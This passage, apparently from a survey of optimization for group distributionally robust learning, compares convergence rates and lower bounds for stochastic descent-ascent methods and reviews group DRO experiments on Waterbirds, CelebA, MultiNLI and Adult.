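Consider two groups with losses θ and −θ, exact gradients, equal weights and θ = c = 1. Let h = μ = k = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ℓ = 1.5. The equal weights make the model's gradient zero, so the prediction leaves θ̃ at 1. It moves the weights to (0.6, 0.4) because the first group has the higher loss. At the predicted pair, the model's gradient is 0.2, so the second step moves θ to 0.98, whereas an ordinary simultaneous update would have left it at 1. The second step also moves the weights to (0.609, 0.391). Without momentum, the first weight would have reached 0.599. The projection vector is (−0.05, −0.05), the new momentum is (0.097, −0.097) and the centre moves to 0.99.

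The vector n matters when the solution is on the boundary of the simplex. If all the weight is already on the worst group, the loss differences still push the weights outwards, and ordinary momentum would keep building up in that direction. Subtracting n removes the part that the constraints cancel, so the momentum can settle. The separate batches make each estimate unbiased at the point where the method uses it, unlike the shared example in the five-step algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues.

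SPDE needs order ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations for optimization stationarity and ε⁻⁵ for game stationarity. When the objective is strongly concave in q, it needs order κε⁻⁴ for either. As with exact gradients, the first two rates follow from the third by setting κ to 1/ε² and 1/ε, respectively. FORMDA, an earlier single-loop method, had a bound of about ε^(−13/2) iterations for game stationarity.

These rates require large batches. The bound on the squared error contains a noise term of order σ²/(βM), where M is the batch size, and running more iterations does not reduce this term. For optimization stationarity without curvature, both the batch size and the number of iterations are of order ε⁻³. With ℓ = σ = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's β is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and its batch size is about 43 trillion. The total exceeds 7 × 10²⁵ evaluations, compared with about 8 × 10¹⁴ for SGDA with the constants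 from Lin and colleagues. SPDE has the smaller bound only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

So the better exponent doesn't mean SPDE needs fewer evaluations at realistic accuracies. The constants probably greatly overstate how many it needs in practice, since the proof accumulates many rough inequalities. In an experiment with two groups, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5, about ten million times the value in this example, but the theorem doesn't cover that setting.

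### Reusing earlier gradients

Variance reduction, which ALEG uses for convex losses on a fixed dataset, reduces the need for such large batches. ALEG compares each point with a stored snapshot, whereas VR-SPDE, the variance-reduced form of SPDE, compares it with the previous point:

g_j = g_{j−1} + average over a small batch of [∇f(u_j; z) − ∇f(u_{j−1}; z)],

where u_j is the point (θ, q) at which the method requests its j-th gradient estimate and ∇f(u; z) is the estimate from example z for both variables. The two gradients in each difference come from the same example. At regular intervals, a large batch replaces the running estimate so that errors cannot keep accumulating.

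Suppose a group has two equally likely examples with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². Their gradients differ by 2, so the gradient of one randomly drawn example is off from the group's average gradient by 1. But when θ increases by 0.01, both gradients increase by 0.01, so one example is enough to compute the change in the average gradient without error.

This requires the extra assumption that the expected squared difference between an example's gradients at two points is at most a constant times the squared distance between the points. The assumption holds if every example's loss is smooth and has bounded gradients, but it generally fails for ReLU networks because their gradients can jump.

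Under strong concavity, VR-SPDE needs order κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ evaluations, fewer than κε⁻⁴ when κ is below about 1/ε². Without strong concavity, κ is of order 1/ε for game stationarity, so the rate improves from ε⁻⁵ to ε^(−9/2). For optimization stationarity, κ is of order 1/ε², where the two bounds are equal, so variance reduction leaves the rate at ε⁻⁶. SAPD+ also has a variance-reduced form, which needs order κ²ε⁻³ evaluations under strong concavity.

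A finite dataset may allow a better rate. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* reports a bound of order ε⁻⁴ for PVR-SGDA, a single-loop method that combines smoothing with variance reduction for objectives that are concave in the maximizing variable.

### The rates compared

The table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations. Every row assumes a smooth objective, and those with noise also assume unbiased gradients with bounded variance. A dash means the analysis does not state a separate rate for that measure.

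| Method | Noise | Curvature in q | Optimization stationarity | Game stationarity | Loops | Extra assumptions or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale descent-ascent | No | None | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ | Single | Bounded gradients in θ |
| Perturbed GDA | No | None | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁴ | Single | None |
| Smoothed GDA | No | None | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | Single | None |
| Perturbed Smoothed GDA | No | None | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ | Single | None |
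| Perturbed Smoothed FOAM | No | None | ε⁻³ log(1/ε) | ε^(−5/2) log(1/ε) | Nested | None |
| MC-EGM | No | None | ε⁻³ | ε^(−5/2) | Single | None |
| MC-EGM | No | Strongly concave | √κ ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² | Single | None |
| Smoothed-AGDA | No | PŁ | κε⁻² | κε⁻² | Single | Unconstrained q |
| SGDA | Yes | None | ε⁻⁸ | – | Single | Bounded gradients in θ |
| SAPD+ | Yes | None | ε⁻⁶ | – | Nested | Bounded set for q |
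| SPDE | Yes | None | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁵ | Single | Large batches |
| VR-SPDE | Yes | None | ε⁻⁶ | ε^(−9/2) | Single | Smooth example gradients on average, periodic large batches |
| Smoothed-AGDA | Yes | PŁ | κ²ε⁻⁴ | κ²ε⁻⁴ | Single | Unconstrained q, small ε |
| SAPD+ | Yes | Strongly concave | κε⁻⁴ | – | Nested | None |
| SPDE | Yes | Strongly concave | κε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ | Single | Large batches |
| VR-SPDE | Yes | Strongly concave | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | Single | Smooth example gradients on average, periodic large batches |

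None of these results, as stated, covers multiplicative weights. MC-EGM, SAPD+, both forms of SPDE and the methods of Li and colleagues keep the weights on the simplex with Euclidean projections, and Smoothed-AGDA puts no constraints on q. Switching to a projection takes little computation, since it only involves sorting m numbers, but the resulting algorithm differs from standard group DRO.

Smoothing looks easier to transfer to multiplicative weights than dual perturbation, because it changes only the model step and the local calculation for the two-group example already used multiplicative weights. The natural dual perturbation for multiplicative weights is an entropy bonus of strength τ. Its gradient contains −τ ln q_g, which is unbounded as the weight q_g approaches zero, so a small τ does not guarantee a small change in the game residual. Zhang and colleagues mention one single-loop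 method with a more general geometry, the mirror descent ascent method MDA. Its reported rate of √κ ε⁻² is for exact gradients and strongly concave objectives, and uses its own stationarity measure.

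## Lower bounds for SGDA and for all gradient methods

The guarantees so far for non-convex losses are upper bounds, each giving a number of gradient evaluations that is enough for every problem in some class. SGDA has worse upper bounds than the modified methods, but this doesn't prove that it is slower, because a better proof might close the gap. A lower bound can rule out such a proof by showing that a method needs at least a certain number of evaluations on some problem in the class.

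A lower bound for one algorithm is proved by constructing a problem on which that algorithm is slow even with the best step sizes. A lower bound for all gradient methods applies to every algorithm that gets information about the problem only through gradients. It must hold for the fastest of these methods too, so it is often much smaller. If SGDA's upper bound matches only a lower bound for SGDA, further analysis can't improve SGDA's rate, but a different algorithm might be faster.

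### Why tuning cannot speed up SGDA

Under the PŁ condition, Ha proves a lower bound for SGDA that has the same order as its upper bound:

κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴ steps.

The SGDA lower bound holds for alternating and simultaneous updates with any fixed timescale ratio ρ and any non-increasing step sizes, even if these are tuned with full knowledge of ℓ, κ, Δ, σ and the run length T. A ratio of order κ² with constant step sizes is therefore optimal up to constant factors, and no such tuning lets SGDA match the κ²ε⁻⁴ complexity that Smoothed-AGDA achieves for small ε. The proof doesn't cover step sizes that rise and fall during the run or are sometimes negative.

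For ratios of at least order κ², Ha combines three constructions. Here η is the ascent step size, η/ρ is the model's step size, and y is the adversary's variable.

The quadratic game f(θ, y) = ((ℓ + μ)/4)(θy − y²) rules out large ascent steps. For a fixed θ, the best y is θ/2, but a step size of 8/ℓ or more overshoots it and at least triples the distance from θ/2. For example, with θ fixed at 1 and η = 8/(ℓ + μ), y goes from 0 to 2, then −4, then 14. These swings also move θ, which at every second step is at least as far from the minimum as at the start. If at least half of the steps are this large, the average squared gradient stays of order ℓΔ.

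Small steps make slow progress on a long slope, a part of the function that depends only on the model and falls at a constant rate G throughout the run. If the ascent step sizes add up to S, the model moves by GS/ρ and the function falls by G²S/ρ. The total fall is at most Δ, so G² can be of order ρΔ/S. With S/ρ = 100 and ℓ = Δ = 1, the gradient is about 0.1 at every step. Over T steps, ascent step sizes below 8/ℓ add up to at most 8T/ℓ, so reducing the squared gradient to ε² takes at least order ρℓΔ/ε² steps. For ρ of order κ², this is the first term of the bound.

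The noisy part transfers the adversary's errors to the model. Its mechanism is easiest to see with a fixed shift δ in the game

g(θ; a, b) = ℓθa − (ℓ/(2κ))[a² + (a + b + δ)²],

where the adversary chooses a and b. Its best response is a = κθ and b = −κθ − δ, and the maximum is ℓκθ²/2, so the shift does not affect Φ. But it does affect the path of SGDA. Suppose all three variables start at 0, where θ is already optimal. The adversary only needs to lower b to −δ, but gradient ascent lowers both a and b at first, and a returns to 0 only as b approaches −δ. While a is negative, the model's gradient ℓa pushes θ upwards, by about κδ/ρ in total.

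With κ = 10, ℓ = δ = 1 and ρ = 1,600, θ rises to about 0.006, where the slope of Φ is about 0.06. This error forms while the ascent step sizes add up to roughly κ/ℓ = 10. Because the model moves slowly, the step sizes must add up to about another ρ/(ℓκ) = 160 for the error to decay.

Ha turns gradient noise into such a shift by adding a third variable s and replacing δ with √κ ησ sin²(πs/(2ησ)), up to constants. A gradient error of σ or −σ, each equally likely, moves s from 0 to ησ or −ησ. The squared sine equals 1 at both points, so errors that average to zero still push θ in the same direction. Each step has its own copy of these variables, including a coordinate of θ. Together, the copies raise the average squared gradient by order κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT).

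Larger steps reduce the slope's contribution, ρΔ/S, but increase the noise's contribution. The product of the two contributions is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T for any S and ρ, so the larger one is at least the square root of this product. Reducing the larger one to ε² therefore takes at least order κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴ steps, which is the second term of the bound.

### Why strong concavity allows κ³

The noisy part satisfies the PŁ condition but is not concave, let alone strongly concave. If a function is concave, the midpoint of any two maximizers is also a maximizer. When θ = 0, setting a = b = 0 is optimal with both s = 0 and s = 2ησ, because the shift is zero at both values. At their midpoint, s = ησ, the shift is not zero, so a = b = 0 is not optimal.

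This is why the κ⁴ bound does not contradict the upper bound of κ³ε⁻⁴ that Lin and colleagues proved for strongly concave problems with large batches. Larger batches would not reconcile the two bounds. Averaging over M examples divides the noise term in the number of steps by M, but each step then requires M evaluations, so the total remains at least of order κ⁴ε⁻⁴ under the PŁ condition.

The extra factor of κ comes from the √κ in the shift, which is squared in the bound. If we remove s and let the noise act directly on b, the game is a strongly concave quadratic, an error shifts b by only ησ, and the same calculation gives κ³ℓΔσ²/ε⁴. This rough calculation is not a full proof, but it suggests that κ³ is the right order for SGDA under strong concavity when the ratio is at least of order κ². Some gap remains, since the best upper bounds from the earlier proofs with a batch of one are κ³ε⁻⁵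 and κ⁴ε⁻⁴.

With exact gradients, strong concavity does not help SGDA. In *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2022) construct a strongly concave problem on which descent-ascent needs on the order of κ²Δ/ε² steps. They prove the same lower bound for extragradient and the optimistic method, so these remedies for cycling do not improve the rate.

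### Ratios of smaller order than κ²

Ha also proves that SGDA can fail to converge if the adversary is too slow. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for any ratio up to cκ² and any non-increasing step sizes, some problem keeps ‖∇Φ‖² at order ℓΔ or higher at every step. This holds even with exact gradients, and for both update orders. Φ is a simple convex quadratic in these problems, so the shape of the worst-case loss does not cause the failure.

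The construction starts from √2 θ·a, where θ and a have two entries each. With equal step sizes, θ and a circle the solution, as in the game f = xy. Subtracting ‖a‖² makes the maximum over a finite, with Φ(θ) = ‖θ‖²/2, but it also damps the circling. Ha therefore adds a variable b and subtracts ½‖R(a, b)‖². For every a, some b makes R zero, so the extra term does not change Φ. But R is not zero along the orbit, and the extra term's gradient cancels the damping there. The objective stays 5/4 below its maximum over a and b forever, because the movement of θ widens the gap as fast as the ascent steps narrow it.

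Mourrat's periodic orbits were a result about continuous time. Nearby runs approach Ha's orbit, so it also traps runs with small but finite steps.

To obtain other step-size ratios, Ha stretches the adversary's variables √ρ times as much as the model's. This turns a run with equal step sizes into one with ratio ρ, but it reduces the PŁ constant to order ℓ/√ρ. The condition number is then of order √ρ, so the construction works for ratios up to order κ².

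The theorem leaves c unspecified, so it rules out a ratio of κ^1.5 for large κ but perhaps not κ²/100. It also does not apply to strongly concave problems, because the adversary's objective curves upwards in one direction along the orbit. For strongly concave problems, Ha reports a 2022 result by Li, Farnia and colleagues that a ratio of order κ is enough for convergence near a solution and that smaller ratios can fail. The two-group example with an entropy bonus of strength τ is consistent with this result, since it was locally stable once ρ exceeded the downward curvature divided by τ, a threshold that is at most of order κ. These results leave open whether a ratio between κ and κ² is enough from every starting point.

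### Two-timescale updates with a concave adversary

Li and colleagues list upper and lower bounds of the same order, ℓ³G²D²Δ/ε⁶, for two-timescale descent-ascent with exact gradients and a concave adversary. They list this order for both optimization and game stationarity, citing Mahdavinia and colleagues among others.

With noisy gradients, the upper bound of Lin and colleagues is of order ε⁻⁸, and no one appears to have proved a matching lower bound. The tightness results that Li and colleagues list are for exact gradients, and Ha leaves concave adversaries to future work. Exact gradients are a special case of noisy ones, so the true exponent for SGDA lies between 6 and 8, a range that amounts to a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1.

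### Zero-chains

A lower bound for all gradient methods must hold for any update rule, so it relies on limiting what a method can learn from each gradient. The standard construction is a zero-chain, a function whose coordinates a method can discover only one at a time. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) uses a chain by Carmon and colleagues. Its first term depends only on u₁. Each of the other terms links two neighbouring coordinates, uᵢ and uᵢ₊₁, and is flat as long as |uᵢ| is at most ½.

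At the origin, only the first entry of the gradient is non-zero. A method has to move u₁ before any gradient contains information about u₂, then move u₂ before any gradient contains information about u₃, and so on. The gradient's length exceeds 1 until the last coordinate has moved, so a chain of 1,000 coordinates takes at least 1,000 gradients. The argument covers zero-respecting methods, which change a coordinate only after an earlier gradient had a non-zero entry there. SGDA, momentum, extragradient and smoothing are zero-respecting if they start at zero and any constraints keep zero entries at zero.

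Smoothness and the initial gap limit the length of the chain. Keeping the gradient at about ε requires each coordinate to move by about ε/ℓ, which lowers the function by about ε²/ℓ. A total decrease of Δ therefore allows on the order of ℓΔ/ε² coordinates. This count is the lower bound for ordinary non-convex minimization with exact gradients.

Noise makes each coordinate harder to discover. Suppose the next coordinate's entry in the gradient is ε. The noisy estimate of it equals ε/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so it is unbiased and has a variance of about ε²/p. If the variance can be as large as σ², p can be as small as ε²/σ². A method then needs about σ²/ε² estimates to discover each coordinate and about ℓΔσ²/ε⁴ for the whole chain.

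### Hiding the chain behind the adversary

A minimax problem can make the signal even weaker. Zhang, Wu and Yang place the chain H in the adversary's variable:

f(θ, y) = αH(βy) − (ν/2)‖y − γθ‖²,

where α, β, ν and γ are constants. The quadratic term pulls y towards γθ and has no noise, so new coordinates appear only through the noisy estimates of the chain's gradient. With γ of order √κ, the gradient of Φ is about √κ times as long as the chain's gradient in y. A gradient of Φ of length ε therefore corresponds to a signal of only ε/√κ. The probability p falls to ε²/(κσ²), and the total rises to order κℓΔσ²/ε⁴. With κ = 100, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = σ = Δ = 1, the method has to discover about 100 coordinates, each of which takes 10,000 estimates, compared with 100 in ordinary minimization.

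Zhou (2026) independently proved a bound of the same order with the adversary's variable confined to a box, in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*. That proof also weakens each link's signal to order ε/√κ. Both papers appeared in September 2026, and their bounds match the rates of SAPD+ and SPDE. The best earlier bound with noise, in *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021), had a factor of only κ^(1/3). At κ = 1,000, this factor is 10, compared with 1,000 in the new bounds and a billion in SGDA's upper bound of κ³ε⁻⁴.

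For concave adversaries, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) inserts a block of the adversary's coordinates between each pair of neighbouring model coordinates. Information has to pass through the whole block before the next model coordinate can change. Blocks of about ℓD/ε coordinates, where D bounds the diameter of the adversary's set, increase the lower bound for exact gradients from ε⁻² to ε⁻³.

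A rough calculation shows how noise then leads to ε⁻⁶. If a vector of length D spreads over a block of N coordinates, each entry is about D/√N and neighbouring entries differ by about D/N^1.5. The signal comes from these differences and is about ℓD/N^1.5. For ℓ = D = σ = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, N is 10 and the signal is about 0.03, so each coordinate in a block takes about 1,000 estimates. With 10 coordinates per block and 100 blocks, the total is a million, or ε⁻⁶. Wu and colleagues apply the noise only to the adversary's coordinates and clip the terms that link them to keep the variance bounded.

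Setting κ to 1/ε² in the bounds for strong concavity gives the same exponents, but Wu and colleagues point out that this substitution is not a proof. As the strong concavity weakens, the adversary's best responses may leave the bounded set, which changes Φ.

The table compares the bounds for SGDA with those for all gradient methods, omitting all constants except κ. Ha attributes the PŁ bound for exact gradients in the last column to a 2026 result by Pan and Li. Strongly concave problems satisfy the PŁ condition, so the lower bound for strongly concave problems with noisy gradients also applies to the PŁ case.

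| Adversary's objective | Noise | SGDA, upper bound | SGDA, lower bound | All methods, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PŁ | No | κ²ε⁻² | κ²ε⁻² | κε⁻² |
| PŁ | Yes | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| Strongly concave | No | κ²ε⁻² | κ²ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² |
| Strongly concave | Yes | κ³ε⁻⁴ with large batches | No separate bound | κε⁻⁴ |
| Concave | No | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ |
| Concave | Yes | ε⁻⁸ | None above ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |

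### Methods that reuse an example at several points

Some lower bounds for stochastic gradients don't apply to variance-reduced methods, because they allow only one gradient evaluation per random draw. In ordinary non-convex minimization, variance reduction lowers the number of gradient evaluations from order ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³, so it might also have improved on ε⁻⁶ for minimax problems.

Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, ruled this out in October for concave adversaries and zero-respecting methods. They prove a lower bound of order ε⁻³ + σ²ε⁻⁶ on the number of random draws. The bound holds even if the method can evaluate each draw at any finite number of points chosen in advance, and even if the noise satisfies the extra assumption behind variance reduction, that an example's gradient changes gradually on average. The ε⁻⁶ rate of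 VR-SPDE therefore has the best possible exponent for these methods.

Under strong concavity, variance reduction can help. Song and Xu prove a lower bound of κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ at high accuracy, as do Zhang, Wu and Yang. This bound again matches the complexity of VR-SPDE.

The construction of Zhang, Wu and Yang also shows why variance reduction improves on κε⁻⁴ only when κ is below about σ²/ε². A coordinate must appear gradually as the query point moves to remain hidden from a method that compares gradients from the same draw. The rarer the signal, the larger the changes when it appears, and the average size of these changes grows like 1/√p. The chain in the lifted problem has a curvature of only about μ, so the smoothness limit ℓ allows 1/√p to be as large as κ. Substituting p = ε²/(κσ²) gives the condition κ ≥ σ²/ε². Above that threshold, the coordinates can be hidden as well as they could without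 the extra assumption, so variance reduction does not improve the exponents.

### What the bounds leave open for group DRO

The adversary in group DRO has a linear objective and only m weights, but the hard problems above have neither property. In the noisy example for concave adversaries, the number of adversary coordinates grows like ε⁻³ and is about 1,000 at ε = 0.1, whereas Waterbirds has only 4 group weights. Zhang, Wu and Yang leave open whether comparable lower bounds hold in a fixed or low dimension.

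The hard problems also need terms that link the adversary's coordinates, such as (y₁ − y₂)², to pass information along a block. In group DRO, one example from each group is enough to estimate the adversary's whole gradient, so an algorithm has no long chain of coordinates to work through.

The linear objective matters even with exact gradients. The very fast adversary from the analysis of unregularized weights reaches order ε⁻⁴ by using ascent steps much larger than 1/ℓ, so the ε⁻⁶ lower bound for two-timescale descent-ascent does not hold for group DRO with that tuning. Regularized weights similarly avoid Ha's constructions. With a quadratic penalty and exact losses, ascent steps up to 1/μ do not overshoot, whereas the quadratic game above becomes unstable at 8/ℓ. The cycling example does not apply here because it needs an objective that is not concave. Its dimension would not rule it out,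 since it needs only five adversary variables.

Lower bounds for ordinary non-convex minimization carry over to group DRO, because the two problems are the same when all groups have the same loss. These bounds are of order ε⁻² evaluations with exact gradients and ε⁻⁴ with noisy ones. The best general upper bounds without a penalty are ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁶, respectively. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the lower and upper bounds for the noisy problem are 10,000 and 1 million evaluations. These lower bounds do not depend on m, unlike the bound of Soma and colleagues for convex losses. Standard group DRO is not zero-respecting, because rescaling changes the weights of groups that are not in the batch.

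Group DRO avoids a much harder problem because its adversary's objective is linear, and therefore concave. Without concavity or a substitute such as the PŁ condition, finding even an approximately stationary point of a minimax problem can be computationally intractable. Ha cites Daskalakis et al. (2021) and Bernasconi et al. (2026) for this result. The difficulty could return if the adversary could also alter the examples, since its objective might then no longer be concave.

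## Experiments with neural networks and simulated problems

The upper and lower bounds describe the hardest problems in a class, and the upper bounds guarantee realistic accuracies only after far more steps than anyone runs. Experiments show how the updates behave on particular problems. However, most experiments with group DRO report test accuracy, which depends on both how well training solves the game and how well the model generalizes.

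### The first tests on neural networks

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from dark hair | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
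| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with negation |

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which gives a more reliable estimate of accuracy on the rare groups.

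Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a convolutional network, on images and BERT, an early language model, on text, starting both from pretrained parameters. For images, they used batches of 128, momentum of 0.9 and a constant model step size η_θ. With the usual penalty on large parameters, η_θ was 0.001 for Waterbirds and 0.0001 for CelebA. With a much stronger penalty, it was 0.00001 for both. These were the largest values at which training remained stable. They trained BERT using the AdamW optimizer with a step size that started at 0.00002 and fell linearly. For BERT, they used batches of 32 instead of the software's default of 8, which made training less noisy and slightly improved worst-group accuracy.

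They tuned the model step size for average-loss training and reused it for group DRO. The paper doesn't report η_q, so the timescale ratio is unknown. If η_q was 0.01, as in the CT study, the ratio was between 10 and 1,000 for the image models. Momentum of 0.9 makes the model's long-run step about ten times larger, which would reduce the effective ratio to between 1 and 100.

They also report no measurements of the instability they saw in the earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every iteration. Noise in the group losses is a plausible cause. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, and each batch contains 32 examples from each group. The wrong group would then have the higher estimated loss in about a third of batches. An algorithm that picks a single group would keep switching between the two, while small multiplicative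 updates would change the group weights only slightly after each batch.

### Optimization and generalization

Sagawa and colleagues compared long training runs, runs with the strong penalty, and runs stopped early. The long runs lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. The runs stopped early lasted one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

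| Training | Dataset | Average loss, training data | Average loss, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Long run | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Long run | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
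| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

In the long runs, both methods brought every group's training loss close to zero. Since the loss cannot be negative, the worst-group gap on the training data was also close to zero. A convergence theorem for the training objective could not guarantee more than this, yet the CelebA model still misclassified most of the worst group at test time. Group DRO kept a 17-point lead on Waterbirds but had almost no advantage on the other two datasets.

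The adversary also has little effect once all losses are small. If two groups' losses differ by 0.001 and η_q is 0.01, the logarithm of their weight ratio changes by only 0.1 in 10,000 steps. The model's gradients are small too, so the group weights hardly affect its updates.

The results with the strong penalty are more informative about optimization, because the model could not fit every example and the objective determined which errors remained. On the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy was 97.5% with group DRO and 35.7% with average-loss training, so descent-ascent found a far better solution to the worst-group problem. We can't tell how close it came to the best possible solution, because nobody knows the minimum of Φ for these networks.

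Early stopping gave good test results without convergence. One epoch of Waterbirds is only 38 updates, and Sagawa and colleagues note that the group losses had not stabilized in such runs. Compared with the strong penalty, early stopping gave much lower worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training data (74.2% versus 97.5%) but slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the test data (86.0% versus 84.6%). Solving the training problem more accurately therefore does not always improve worst-group test accuracy.

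The gap between 86.0% and 6.7% also exaggerates the advantage of group DRO, because one epoch is a poor setting for average-loss training, which reached 60.0% in the long training run.

### What the changing weights add

A fairer comparison uses the best settings for each method and includes a simple alternative that samples every group equally often and keeps the weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and stopping times and chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

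| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling produces most of the improvement. Group DRO adds 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, which is 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors if the errors of the two methods are independent. Group DRO could also use an extra setting, the group adjustment described below, so some of this difference may not come from the changing weights.

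The evidence from MultiNLI is much stronger. The difference there is 12.9 points, or about six standard errors, and equal sampling did slightly worse than average-loss training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rare group. An adversary can correct this, because a group loses weight relative to the others once its loss falls below theirs.

The length of the runs also affects how much the weights can change. If η_q was 0.01 and one group's loss exceeded another's by 1 throughout the single Waterbirds epoch, its weight relative to the other's would grow by a factor of only exp(0.38), or 1.46. The five-step algorithm also draws the groups equally often, so equal sampling probably explains most of the accuracy after one epoch. One epoch of CelebA has about 1,270 updates, enough for the same difference in loss to move nearly all the weight to one group.

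The group adjustment adds C/√n_g to the loss of group g, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant. It compensates for small groups tending to do worse on test data than on training data. In the Waterbirds run with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. With C = 2, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra loss of 0.27. The adversary keeps moving weight towards them until their training loss is well below that of the larger groups.

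On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%. C = 2 worked best on the Waterbirds validation data, and C = 4 favoured the small groups too much. The adjustment does not make the optimization problem harder in any important way, because it only adds constants to the group losses. The objective is still linear in q, and the model's gradient for given weights is unchanged.

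In a supplementary test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained with 64 groups. They replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% when it minimized average loss. Under their guarantee for convex losses, training with 64 groups would require over 500 times as many steps as training with 4. The drop in accuracy was modest by comparison, and it may come from the less accurate group definitions rather than from slower convergence.

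### Full-batch training on income data

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* compares ordinary group DRO with its extended version on Adult, a dataset of 47,621 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combine three racial categories with the two income levels. The model is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Every iteration uses all the training data, so there is no mini-batch noise. Each run lasts 200 iterations, with both step sizes set to 0.1.

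Over ten runs, the average worst-group test accuracy was 8% for average-loss training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the extended version. The training data, unlike the test data, were spread evenly over education levels, so these figures include the effect of a deliberate shift. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to about 40–45% when the experimenters changed the mix of education levels in the test data. The models came from the same training splits, so this drop is not evidence about convergence.

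The starting weights could have slowed the adversary because they were proportional to group size, whereas the standard analysis starts from equal weights. In the full dataset, the largest group has 30,301 people and the smallest has 501, so the logarithm of their weight ratio would start at 4.1. With η_q = 0.1, the smaller group's weight would need 205 iterations to catch up if the loss difference were 0.2, slightly longer than the whole run, and 41 if it were 1. Equal starting weights would remove this delay, but the paper does not test them.

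### One-step and two-step updates on convex problems

Simulations with convex losses avoid some of these difficulties, because the training problem has a well-defined solution that a suitable method can find. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained on several labelled data sources for use on a new target population, for which only unlabelled inputs are available. As in group DRO, an adversary chooses a weighting of the sources, but the losses use the target's inputs.

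They solve this problem with Mirror Prox, a two-step method that generalizes extragradient to updates such as multiplicative weights. For smooth convex losses and exact gradients, the gap of its average iterate falls in proportion to 1/T, while the bound for the one-step method falls only in proportion to 1/√T. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes 1,000 iterations with Mirror Prox and a million with the one-step method.

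A version of the two-group game shows how the extra step can matter for the final iterate as well. Let the losses be θ + bθ²/2 and −θ + bθ²/2, with b > 0, so that both curve upwards. Near the solution, simultaneous one-step updates multiply areas in the (θ, u) plane by

1 − bη_θ + η_θη_q,

where u is again half the logarithm of the weight ratio. For small steps, the final iterate settles only if η_q is less than b. With b = 0.05 and both step sizes equal to 0.1, small deviations double about every 278 updates. Two-step updates with the same step sizes halve them about every 92 iterations, although each iteration computes the gradients twice.

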